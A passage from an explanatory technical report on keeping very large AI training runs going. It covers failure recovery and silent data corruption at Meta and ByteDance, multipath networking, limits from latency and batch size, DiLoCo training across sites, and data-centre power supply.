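The all-reduce gives this total to all 12 replicas. Since they all hold the weights from step 99 and apply the same update, they finish step 100 with identical weights. The returning replica contributes no training in that step but participates fully from step 101.

For a returning replica to rejoin without delay, thousands of GPUs have to load their parts of the model within about 20 seconds. They copy them from the healthy replicas instead of from permanent storage. Each healthy GPU writes its state to its server's main memory, and the returning GPUs fetch it over a different network from the one that carries gradients. The fetching is spread across the replicas so that none becomes a bottleneck. The copy stays correct because the weights don't change until the end of a step. At every step, the system also saves a small file with each replica's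 position in the data, so the returning replica doesn't skip or repeat any.

The method loses some training during the repair, because 8,192 GPUs are idle when only one has failed. Smaller replicas would leave fewer GPUs idle, but each must still hold the entire model, so memory limits how small they can be. Meta moves some of the optimiser's values into main memory to make room and has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

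### What Meta's method gains

Salpekar and colleagues calculate the improvement as follows. A failure still occurs every 18 minutes and a full repair still takes 10. For three of those minutes the whole cluster stops, and for the other seven it trains with 11 of its 12 replicas. The effective share is therefore

**(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%**

The 11/18 in the published formula must be a misprint for 11/12. The fraction stands for 11 working replicas out of 12, and 11/18 would give 68% instead of the paper's stated result of 80%.

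The test results were less favourable than this calculation. When the engineers shut down a replica, the cluster stopped for about three minutes, twice as long as they expected. A system that prevents sudden changes in electricity use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. When the replica returned, the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, partly because the returning replica's first step was slow. In total, the cluster lost 4 minutes 40 seconds per failure, which gives an effective share of 72%. If the engineers' fixes for the two 45-second delays work, the loss falls to just over three minutes and the share rises to 79%.

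| Time between failures | Restarting everything | Restarting one replica, 3-minute stop | Restarting one replica, both measured stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

The method raises the effective share by 10 to 13 percentage points when failures are 50 minutes apart, and by 28 to 36 points when they are 18 minutes apart. It is worth using in either case, since 10% of a 100,000-GPU cluster is 10,000 GPUs.

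Google appears to do something similar. Salpekar and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 2.5 report, which says training continues on fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure but does not explain how.

### Crashes, slow machines and silent data corruption

These calculations assume that the system quickly identifies which machine to replace. *SCOUT* (2026) argues that diagnosis becomes the main source of delay as saving and restoring checkpoints gets faster.

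Crashes are the easiest failures to diagnose because the machine reports an error or disappears. But a fault can also make the job hang, and then every GPU looks stuck because they are all waiting for one another. Meta has a tool that traces these dependencies back to the machine that isn't waiting for any other. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of hundreds of GPUs. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few servers in the rest. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs of 32,000 GPUs.

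One slow machine, such as an overheated GPU that has lowered its clock rate, can slow an entire synchronous run without stopping it. Ordinary monitoring does little to identify the machine, because computing speed and network traffic fall across the whole cluster at once. Meta's tool instead adds up the time each GPU spends in group communication. The slow GPU usually has the lowest total because it starts communicating last, when the others are already waiting.

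Silent data corruption is harder to catch. A faulty chip produces wrong numbers without raising an error, so the run continues. The all-reduce then combines the bad gradient with the good ones and sends the result to every replica. Because all the replicas receive the same wrong update, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused only 37 interruptions, but engineers took between several hours and several days to investigate them. They traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also built a test that runs the same training steps on each server, with all sources of randomness removed, and compares the results. A server whose results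 differ from the others' is faulty.

At the same rate per server, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have such an interruption about every 15 hours, so new cases would often arrive before engineers had solved the previous one. Other large runs have had fewer. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and an estimate by Google of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These counts include only the faults that were detected.

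Training tolerates a good deal of noise, so an undetected fault is not always harmful. To measure how much it tolerates, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an H100, recorded the wrong numbers they produced, and inserted those errors into 7,664 training runs. The runs generally withstood rare errors, but defects in some circuits, combined with some number formats, made training fail even at moderate error rates. The runs were small, averaging about an hour and a half of computing each, so they provide little evidence about damage that builds up over months.

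Experiments on small models also suggest that protection against silent data corruption can require little extra computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults cause a brief spike in the loss, while others push the parameters onto a permanently different path. Recomputing the latest step whenever they detected a suspicious update largely removed the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the most damaging errors in the forward pass occur where the model calculates how strongly each token should draw on the others. Repeating that calculation, together with two other safeguards, added 1.65–6.76% to the training time of models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The same percentage would be a substantial amount of computing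 time on a frontier run, and nobody has shown that the same parts of the model are the most vulnerable at that size.

### ByteDance's approach: remove first, diagnose later

ByteDance's ByteRobust system leaves some machines unused so that training can restart quickly after a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an effective training time of up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

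In a record of 778,135 training jobs over three months, 11% of incidents were hangs, slowdowns or invalid numbers, with no error message to identify the faulty machine. In another 17%, engineers had deliberately stopped a job to change its code or data. Such changes are routine in a run that lasts months, but they complicate diagnosis because a crash after an update could come from either the new code or a bad machine.

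ByteRobust first checks for faults that clearly point to one machine. It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network equipment every 30, whereas the training software might wait 10 minutes before timing out. If the cause is unclear, the system stops the job and tests the machines. If they all pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job on the same hardware. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after the first checks solved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23% and undoing code changes 9%.

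For the 1.2% of failures that persist after these steps, ByteRobust searches for the faulty machine by rerunning the job on small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, it might first test six groups of four consecutive machines and find an error in the group 12–15. It then regroups them so that each group contains every sixth machine, and the error appears in the group 1, 7, 13, 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so the system identifies it as faulty.

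When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what each process was doing. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the program, so the system looks for outliers and removes the whole pipeline group they belong to. In a 9,600-GPU job, it usually removes eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a longer investigation would leave 1,200 machines idle.

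Spare machines with the software already loaded then take over. Failures rarely hit several machines at once, so a job on 1,024 machines needs only four spares. ByteRobust saves checkpoints to the main memory of other machines at every training step, which reduces training speed by less than 0.9%. It stores each copy outside the groups of the machine it protects, because removing a whole group could otherwise destroy both the original and the copy. It also delays non-urgent code changes until the next failure, so that one restart handles both.

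The 97% figure might not carry over to a cluster 10 times as large. The three-month job had 175 recorded incidents, about one every 12 hours, so a 3% loss of time works out to about 22 minutes per incident. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 71 minutes. If each still took 22 minutes, the run would lose 31% of its time. ByteRobust also hasn't solved silent corruption. The NVIDIA diagnostic tool it uses finds only 70% of the faulty machines, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the rest.

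### Other designs from 2026

Several research groups are trying to avoid full restarts in other ways. *PHOENIX* (2026) copies the optimiser's values to other machines at every step and swaps in a spare machine without ending the job. Restoring the model takes almost the same time at any size. Reconnecting the machines takes most of the recovery time, as Meta also found.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Leto* that many failures leave the hardware usable. A memory error, for instance, may kill a program without damaging the GPU. Their system keeps the model in GPU memory under the control of a separate program, and keeps a second copy of the training program on standby with its connections already open. After a failure, the standby copy resumes training with the model already in memory, without loading anything or repeating any steps.

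A conventional recovery on 64 GPUs, with checkpoints in memory and spares ready, took 88 seconds, 53 of which were spent repeating lost work. *Leto* recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems on clusters of up to 72 GPUs. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one failure every 10 minutes, its effective share stayed above 95%. The simulation excluded failures that break the hardware, for which *Leto* falls back on ordinary checkpoints. In ByteDance's large jobs, restarting on the same hardware solved only about 23% of failures.

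*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the machines do extra work so that every step uses the full batch. It assigns each replica its own share of the data plus copies of several others' shares. When a replica fails, another computes the missing share, and the system reorders the work so that as little as possible is done twice. Meta's method instead uses less data until the replica returns.

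With *SPARe*, replicas compute two to three shares per step on average, so only a third to a half of their work is new. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, it still finished training in 40–50% less time than simple duplication. This much redundancy makes sense only if ordinary training would do worse, as Lee and colleagues expect. They project that a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes and could need more than an hour for each full restart, in which case ordinary training would never progress.

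### Failures during reinforcement learning

*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why recovery methods designed for pretraining work poorly in reinforcement learning, where some machines generate attempts and others train on them.

The first difficulty is telling whether a machine has failed. In pretraining, something is almost certainly wrong if a GPU does nothing for several minutes. In reinforcement learning, the GPU may be waiting for a web search or a program test to finish. Treating each idle GPU as broken causes needless restarts, but waiting until the whole cluster is idle can leave a real failure unnoticed for hours. The system that Chen and colleagues built therefore tests training and generating machines differently. It flags a training machine as possibly failed after five minutes without arithmetic during the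 training phase. It flags a generating machine after 60 seconds without output, then checks whether the machine still responds.

Restarting everything also wastes more work, because generating attempts takes about 80% of the time in reasoning tasks and a full restart discards every unfinished attempt. If a generating machine fails, the new system replaces only that machine. If a training machine fails, the training side restarts while the generating machines keep working, and some of them can serve as spares for training.

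Checkpointing is easier in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A single reinforcement learning step can last minutes or even hours, so pausing for up to five seconds to save the weights at every step adds little time. Saving this often also means the training machines don't have to go back several steps after a failure, which would leave them out of sync with the model that produced the latest attempts.

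In a test on 256 GPUs with frequent, deliberately induced failures of the training machines, the effective share was over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust's full restarts. *Belayer* (2026) goes further by recovering interrupted attempts token by token, so a generating machine can fail without losing the answer it was working on. In this respect reinforcement learning suits very large clusters better than pretraining, because fewer machines depend on one another at every moment. However, a single failure on the training side still restarts all the training machines.

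### Will failures limit the size of a run?

Epoch AI has argued that they will not. Its model adds the time spent saving checkpoints to the work lost since the last one:

**share of time lost = c/t + t/(2T)**

For Llama 3, this gives 2.1% of time spent saving and repeating work at the best checkpoint interval. By the same analysis, a cluster would spend all its time this way at about 70 million GPUs with Llama 3's storage system, or about 560 million with checkpoints kept in the memory of other GPUs. If models grow along with the clusters, the limit rises into the billions.

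The formula behind these numbers leaves out the restart time, R, which Epoch AI itself estimates at about five minutes. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes, so ordinary synchronous training would stop making progress at less than a hundredth of the lowest limit in the analysis. With the 10-minute restart that Meta measured, progress would stop at 300,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, failures would come every 30 minutes and a third of the time would be lost. Even these estimates are optimistic, since restarts take longer as clusters grow.

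The analysis is right about what it does cover. ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 1%, and Meta's GPUs load the model from one another in seconds, so storing and copying the state of training is not the obstacle. The supply of spare machines is not the obstacle either. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need about 480 spare servers out of 125,000, even if replacing a broken one took a day.

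Whether failures limit larger runs therefore depends on designs that avoid full restarts. Meta's method loses training time in two ways. First, a failed replica does no training while it is under repair. With replicas of 8,192 GPUs, a 10-minute repair and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, about 2.7% of the GPUs are out of action at any time, however many replicas there are. Second, each failure stops the whole cluster, and these stops take up a larger share of the time as the cluster grows. A million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, so a three-minute stop for each one would leave no time for training. Most of that stop is avoidable, because it comes largely from a slow failure detector and the two delays that Meta says it has fixed. If the stop fell to 45 seconds and replicas could return without a pause, the million GPUs would lose about a quarter of their time to these stops.

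Training on a million GPUs would require 122 replicas of the present size, but Meta designed its all-reduce for at most 16. With only 16 replicas, each would contain 62,500 GPUs and be under repair about a fifth of the time. Using more replicas would avoid this but increase the batch size, possibly beyond the critical batch size.

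## Moving data between chips and between sites

Two measurements describe a connection between chips. Bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and latency is how long a very small message takes to arrive. A transfer takes roughly

**time = latency + size ÷ bandwidth**

so latency matters most for small messages and bandwidth for large ones. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, measured both on a cluster of NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, whose network interfaces have a peak speed of 800 gigabits per second. A two-byte message took 5.09 microseconds between GPUs on the same switch and 6.54 on a longer route. Large amounts of data moved at about 770 gigabits per second on both routes. At that speed a gigabyte takes 10 milliseconds, so a few microseconds of latency make no difference. A single 32-kilobyte message takes only 0.34 microseconds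 to transmit, so nearly all of its delay is latency.

Tensor parallelism needs low latency because chips exchange data several times in every layer, while data parallelism mostly needs bandwidth because it makes one large exchange per step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that in an efficient all-reduce among N chips, each chip receives about 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every gradient value. This is always less than two, so adding replicas barely increases the data each chip receives.

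### Why one late transfer delays every chip

In synchronous training, every chip waits for the gradient exchange, which finishes only when its slowest transfer does. A single step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). If a step needs five million transfers, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being late, the chance that all arrive on time is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so almost every step would run late.

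Congestion and link failures are the two main causes of late transfers. Congestion occurs when working links receive more data than they can carry, for instance because two large transfers share a cable or many machines send to one at once. A link fails when a cable, optical transceiver or switch stops working, though many links only "flap", meaning they drop out and recover soon afterwards. Both problems can lose packets, the small units into which a network divides data, but they need different responses because a congested path will soon be useful again and a broken one may not be.

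RoCE, the usual protocol in AI clusters, handles congestion and lost packets badly, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026). Each connection follows a single path, so two transfers can collide on one link while others are idle. After a lost packet, the sender repeats everything from that packet onwards. To prevent losses, switches usually tell senders to pause, which can hold up unrelated traffic. When Araujo and colleagues had seven machines send to one receiver at the same time, using RoCE with a single connection, a separate transfer to another machine in the rack lost about a quarter of its speed.

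### Many paths instead of one

OpenAI spent two years developing an alternative, the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol, with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and published it in May 2026. MRC runs on all of OpenAI's largest GB200 clusters, including the one in Abilene, Texas.

MRC works with an unusual network layout. The fastest data-centre switches handle 51.2 terabits per second, which engineers can divide into 64 ports of 800 gigabits or 512 ports of 100 gigabits. In a two-tier network of switches with k ports, each first-tier switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the second tier. Each second-tier switch can reach k first-tier switches, so the network joins

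**k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs**

That gives 2,048 GPUs with 64-port switches and 131,072 with 512-port switches. To use the slower ports without losing bandwidth, engineers split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links and attach each link to a separate parallel network, called a plane. Some of OpenAI's clusters use four 200-gigabit planes instead.

A conventional network of 64-port switches needs three tiers to reach 65,536 GPUs, and a fourth to reach 100,000 at full bandwidth. The eight 100-gigabit planes together need 6,144 switches for 131,072 GPUs, three fifths as many per GPU as the three-tier network needs. Data cross at most three switches, compared with five in a three-tier network and seven in a four-tier one. Losing one link between tiers reduces a server's capacity by 3% in the conventional 800-gigabit design, but in the eight-plane design it reduces the server's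 capacity in the affected plane by only 0.4%.

However, slower links are easier to overload, so the layout would perform badly if each transfer used only one path. MRC spreads the packets of a single connection across all the planes, typically over 128 to 256 paths. The packets arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belong, so the receiver can store the data immediately.

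MRC treats congestion and failure differently. A switch with a growing queue marks the packets passing through it, the receiver reports the marks to the sender, and the sender avoids that path for a while. If a packet is lost, the sender treats the path as broken, resends the packet by another route, and sends small test packets to detect when the path works again.

Under severe congestion, a switch with a full queue discards packets, and the sender could treat the loss as a fault in the path. To prevent this, the switch can use trimming, which removes a packet's data and forwards only the short header, ahead of other traffic. The receiver then detects that the data are missing and immediately requests them again.

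OpenAI also stopped its switches from searching for new routes after a failure, a search that can take a conventional network seconds or tens of seconds. Instead, the sender writes the whole route into each packet's address as a list of switches, and every switch forwards packets using a table that almost never changes. This prevents two rerouting systems from interfering with each other. It also makes faults easier to find, because engineers know which route each packet took. Software on the servers uses such routes to test every link in the network once a millisecond.

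### What happened in production

During OpenAI's training runs, several links between the two tiers of switches dropped and came back every minute. OpenAI reports no measurable effect on the jobs and gives these repairs low priority. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, engineers had to reboot four second-tier switches, one of which had stopped forwarding packets while still appearing to work. That failure lost about 580,000 packets and affected roughly a quarter of connections, but training slowed only briefly. MRC was already avoiding the switch by the time it rebooted, so the reboot did not affect the job.

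The link between a GPU's server and the first tier is more vulnerable because it has fewer alternatives. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, one faulty transceiver made four such links flap, three of them to servers in the job. With MRC, throughput across the whole job fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. Under the older design, a failure on one of these links would have ended the job.

Some single points of failure remain. If the transceiver on a GPU's network interface flaps, the interface loses all its planes at once and the connections fail. Araujo and colleagues say this is rare. They have no large cluster on which to compare MRC directly with RoCE. On 64 GPUs, RoCE with one connection per transfer reached about half the possible speed in a large all-reduce, and MRC did better with one connection than RoCE did with 16. MRC reached only about a third of the intended speed when the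 engineers randomly dropped 1% of packets on every plane.

MRC probably does more to keep training speed steady than to prevent crashes. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches, cables and communication timeouts together caused about one interruption in seven. Most of the others came from the servers and their software, which a better network would not prevent.

### Epoch AI's two limits

Even a reliable network has limited bandwidth and some latency. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarises Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, argues that moving data makes training runs inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that latency makes them impossible beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

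Dividing the work into ever smaller pieces limits efficiency. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. Finishing a larger run in the same time requires more chips, so each chip gets smaller matrices, and at some point the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. On an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, moving the data to and from memory takes as long as the arithmetic when the matrices are about 900 numbers wide. Connections between servers are slower than memory, so they impose a stricter limit.

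Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit on training compute as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. In their simulation, the limit is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the newer H100, whose arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. A developer could still exceed this limit by adding chips and accepting lower utilisation.

Adding chips doesn't help with the latency limit, which follows from four premises:

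1. A run lasts three months.
2. Its steps happen one after another. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, the ratio that the "Chinchilla" scaling study found to make best use of compute. With B tokens per step, that takes 20N/B steps.
3. Each step has a minimum duration. The forward and backward passes each involve two matrix multiplications per layer in this simplified model, and every multiplication costs at least 9 microseconds in delays. With 120 layers, a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
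4. A batch cannot usefully exceed about 4 million tokens.

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months, enough to process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model could have 365 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total would be 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or roughly 2 × 10³¹.

Both limits are sensitive to their assumptions. In the simplified formulas, they rise with the square of the run's length and of the batch size, and fall with the square of the number of layers. Extending a run from three months to the 8.6 months that Epoch AI elsewhere considers best would raise both limits about eightfold.

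Developers could also train on fewer tokens per parameter, so that a large model needed fewer steps, but Epoch AI rejects this because it would waste compute. Some developers have instead used more tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio. If a run can process only a fixed number of tokens, a tenfold higher ratio means a model one tenth the size, so the latency limit would fall tenfold.

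The minimum time per step depends on hardware and on the shape of the model. Reducing every delay tenfold would raise the latency limit a hundredfold, but latency has improved more slowly than other measures of GPU performance since 2017. Roughly half of the 9 microseconds is for the network, and the 5 to 6.5 microseconds measured on GB200 clusters in 2026 are no improvement on that. Models with fewer, wider layers would also shorten each step. Epoch AI used an older set of models to infer how depth grows, and the developers of those models had not tested whether shallower ones would do as well.

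Better hardware would do more for the efficiency limit if latency and bandwidth improved together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several versions of an H100 cluster, including one in which NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection within a server, joined every GPU:

| Cluster | Efficiency limit for models without experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| One tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
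| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

### How large can a batch be?

The premise about batch size is the weakest. Larger batches stop helping much once the gradient is accurate enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 by McCandlish and colleagues:

**improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, each training step achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so each step uses twice the compute but makes only a third more progress. A run at the critical batch size needs twice as many steps as one with an unlimited batch size, and twice as many tokens as one with very small batches. *Power Lines* (2025) accordingly defines the critical batch size as the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss divided by the fewest steps that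 can. The optimal batch size is a different quantity, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) relates to the model's final performance rather than to the trade-off with efficiency.

The critical batch size grows during training. While a model is still poor, a few examples are enough to show how to adjust it. As it improves, its remaining errors are subtler, and it takes more examples to tell a useful adjustment from noise. Epoch AI's main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, so it doubles when compute grows 64-fold.

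Later measurements suggest faster growth. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and hardly on model size. *Power Lines* gives their result as

**critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47**

This law gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens for a run on 15 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio would use about 260 trillion tokens and could have batches of around 140 million tokens. Epoch AI, which quotes a slightly lower constant of 17.75, calculates that the law moves the efficiency limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A rule from DeepSeek, in which batch size grows even faster, would move the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic.

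Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to a model of only 302 million parameters, and runs of hundreds of trillions of tokens are far outside the tested range. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the law to choose batch sizes for experiments on up to 152 billion tokens, but kept them at least 20% below the predicted value. The law does not seem to overestimate the critical batch size at small scale. It predicts about 1.2 million for 10.4 billion tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that a batch of 2 million raised the best loss by no more than 0.004.

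Developers have already used batches of well over 4 million tokens. The largest that Hugging Face reports are about 60 million tokens, 15 times as large. By the simple formula, batches of that size would raise the latency limit 225-fold, to more than 10³³ FLOP.

Cost is likely to limit developers before latency does. Even a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would take 5.7 million H100s at Meta's training speed, more than a third of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. At the two prices calculated for Anthropic's runs, the run would cost between $21 billion and $70 billion. The efficiency limit could still matter sooner if batches grow as slowly as Epoch AI's main estimate assumes. Grok 4 used a fortieth of the compute of such a run, and at fivefold yearly growth, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a little over two years after Grok 4.

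A large critical batch size also makes it easier to use more replicas, as Meta's recovery method would require on a million GPUs. Developers can instead keep the batch fixed and give each replica less data, but this shortens each step. With 900 billion active parameters and a batch of 36 million tokens, a step would take about 4.3 seconds on 100,000 GPUs and 0.43 seconds on a million. The network would have a tenth of the time to exchange gradients of the same size.

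### Training across buildings

Companies often spread their chips over several sites because one site cannot get enough electricity. Even 100,000 GPUs have to occupy more than one building, according to Salpekar and colleagues. On Meta's network, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone of a building as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones, and 30 times as high between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic the GPUs could send.

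Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building, so only the gradients that replicas exchange have to travel between buildings. The GPUs pass them around a ring, each sending to one neighbour and receiving from another, which limits the traffic on the shared links. With 12 replicas, a complete exchange takes 22 rounds. Much of this happens during the backward pass, so the GPUs can keep calculating while the data travel.

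The same division of work makes sense over longer distances. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. If tensor parallelism sent data that far four times in each of 120 layers, the delay would add 2.4 seconds to every step. Data parallelism could send data that far as few as two times per step, adding 10 milliseconds.

Bandwidth is the greater problem for data parallelism. At 2 bytes per value, the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 4 terabytes. Sending them once every 20 seconds requires 1.6 terabits per second from each site. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre link and found that one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second. Sending the gradients at that rate would take 38 seconds, but a developer with several wavelengths could still exchange them at every step. Ordinary connections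 between data centres are much slower. At 5 gigabits per second, sending the gradients of even a 12-billion-parameter model takes 38 seconds.

### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each site train by itself for many steps before exchanging anything. All sites start with the same weights and train on different data. After H steps, each site calculates the change in its weights, and the sites average these changes. A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, from which every site continues. If H is 100, the sites send about a hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged updates at every step.

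The original DiLoCo method sends the entire update at once, so it still needs a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues. It also reduces each value sent to 4 bits. The sites must still keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system at Google divides the chips into independent groups called learners. A central program on ordinary CPUs collects each fragment from whichever learners are ready, combines their versions and sends back the result. It can proceed with one learner but usually waits briefly for more while the learners keep calculating. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last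 update. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each learner sent one per step.

This reduced the required bandwidth by about two orders of magnitude, with little effect on quality. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism. Results were similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters.

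Independent learners also reduce the training time lost to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, effective training time was 88% with independent learners and 58% with data parallelism that could continue without failed groups of chips. The assumed failure rate is high, nearly six times Llama 3's rate per chip, but the experiments used only thousands of real chips and simulated failures by removing the corresponding share of the data and leaving the affected learners out of date.

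Not waiting for other learners can damage the model. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds. When the program didn't wait, it often updated the model from one learner at a time, and the average vision score was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight learners. Waiting for all eight reduced effective training time to 84%, but a brief wait produced a score of 37.0 without leaving chips idle.

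Taking more local steps between exchanges also lets the copies drift further apart, which makes their average a poorer guide for the shared model, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets the copies differ somewhat so that chips spend less time waiting. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, it used the chips much better than DiLoCo while making similar training progress.

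Compressing the updates can cause damage that a short test would miss. On a network of only 22,000 parameters, Reddy found that 4-bit updates raised the final loss by 1.8% after 40 exchanges but by 86% after 640, because the copies drifted apart. Applying the same rounded update to the central copy as to the sites' copies removed the extra loss. In a 70-million-parameter language model, early training tolerated even 1-bit updates. But each block of values shares a scaling factor, and a bit error rate of one in a million in those factors ended the run.

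Google DeepMind (2026) also reports using its method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the published quality comparisons, the trillion-token run with 5 billion parameters used the most compute, about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 used nearly 17,000 times as much. Douillard and colleagues expect the method to compare better with ordinary training as models grow, but a developer using it for a frontier run would be relying on that trend to continue far beyond the sizes tested.

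## Electricity, buildings and construction time

Engineers use the word "power" for several different problems. A site's maximum supply, in megawatts, limits how many chips it can run. Synchronous training makes a site's demand rise and fall within seconds, which can endanger the grid even where supply is ample. A new site may also wait years for a grid connection or generators.

### Fitting chips into a fixed supply

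Electricity is now scarcer than accelerators, according to Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, who describe a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. That is 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, although the GPU itself draws at most 1.2. The electricity bill matters little beside the cost of the chips and buildings. What matters is how much computing the site gets from its fixed supply:

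**site throughput = power supply × (performance per GPU ÷ power per GPU)**

Power per GPU includes the GPU's share of server and network power. A GPU's speed rises more slowly than its power use, so a lower power limit slows each GPU but lets the site run more of them. Meta planned for a limit of 960 watts instead of 1,200, which raised the site's total throughput by 10%. After measuring real consumption, engineers raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained about 2% more. Software that adjusts the limits during operation added another 2%. However, a site with more GPUs has more that can fail.

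Synchronous training complicates these adjustments, because slowing one GPU slows the whole job. When a piece of power equipment approaches its limit, Meta's software slightly reduces power to all the GPUs that equipment feeds, rather than sharply reducing it to a few.

### The largest sites

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data centre by power capacity in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's projection for July.

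The record for power rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 megawatts in June 2026, doubling every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

That is slower than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Longer runs have made up most of the difference, since 3.3 times the hardware running for 1.4 times as long gives 4.6 times the compute. Once runs stop getting longer, developers could close the gap by using a larger share of each site's capacity. Grok 4 was trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's projected capacity, though SpaceX shares that site with other users.

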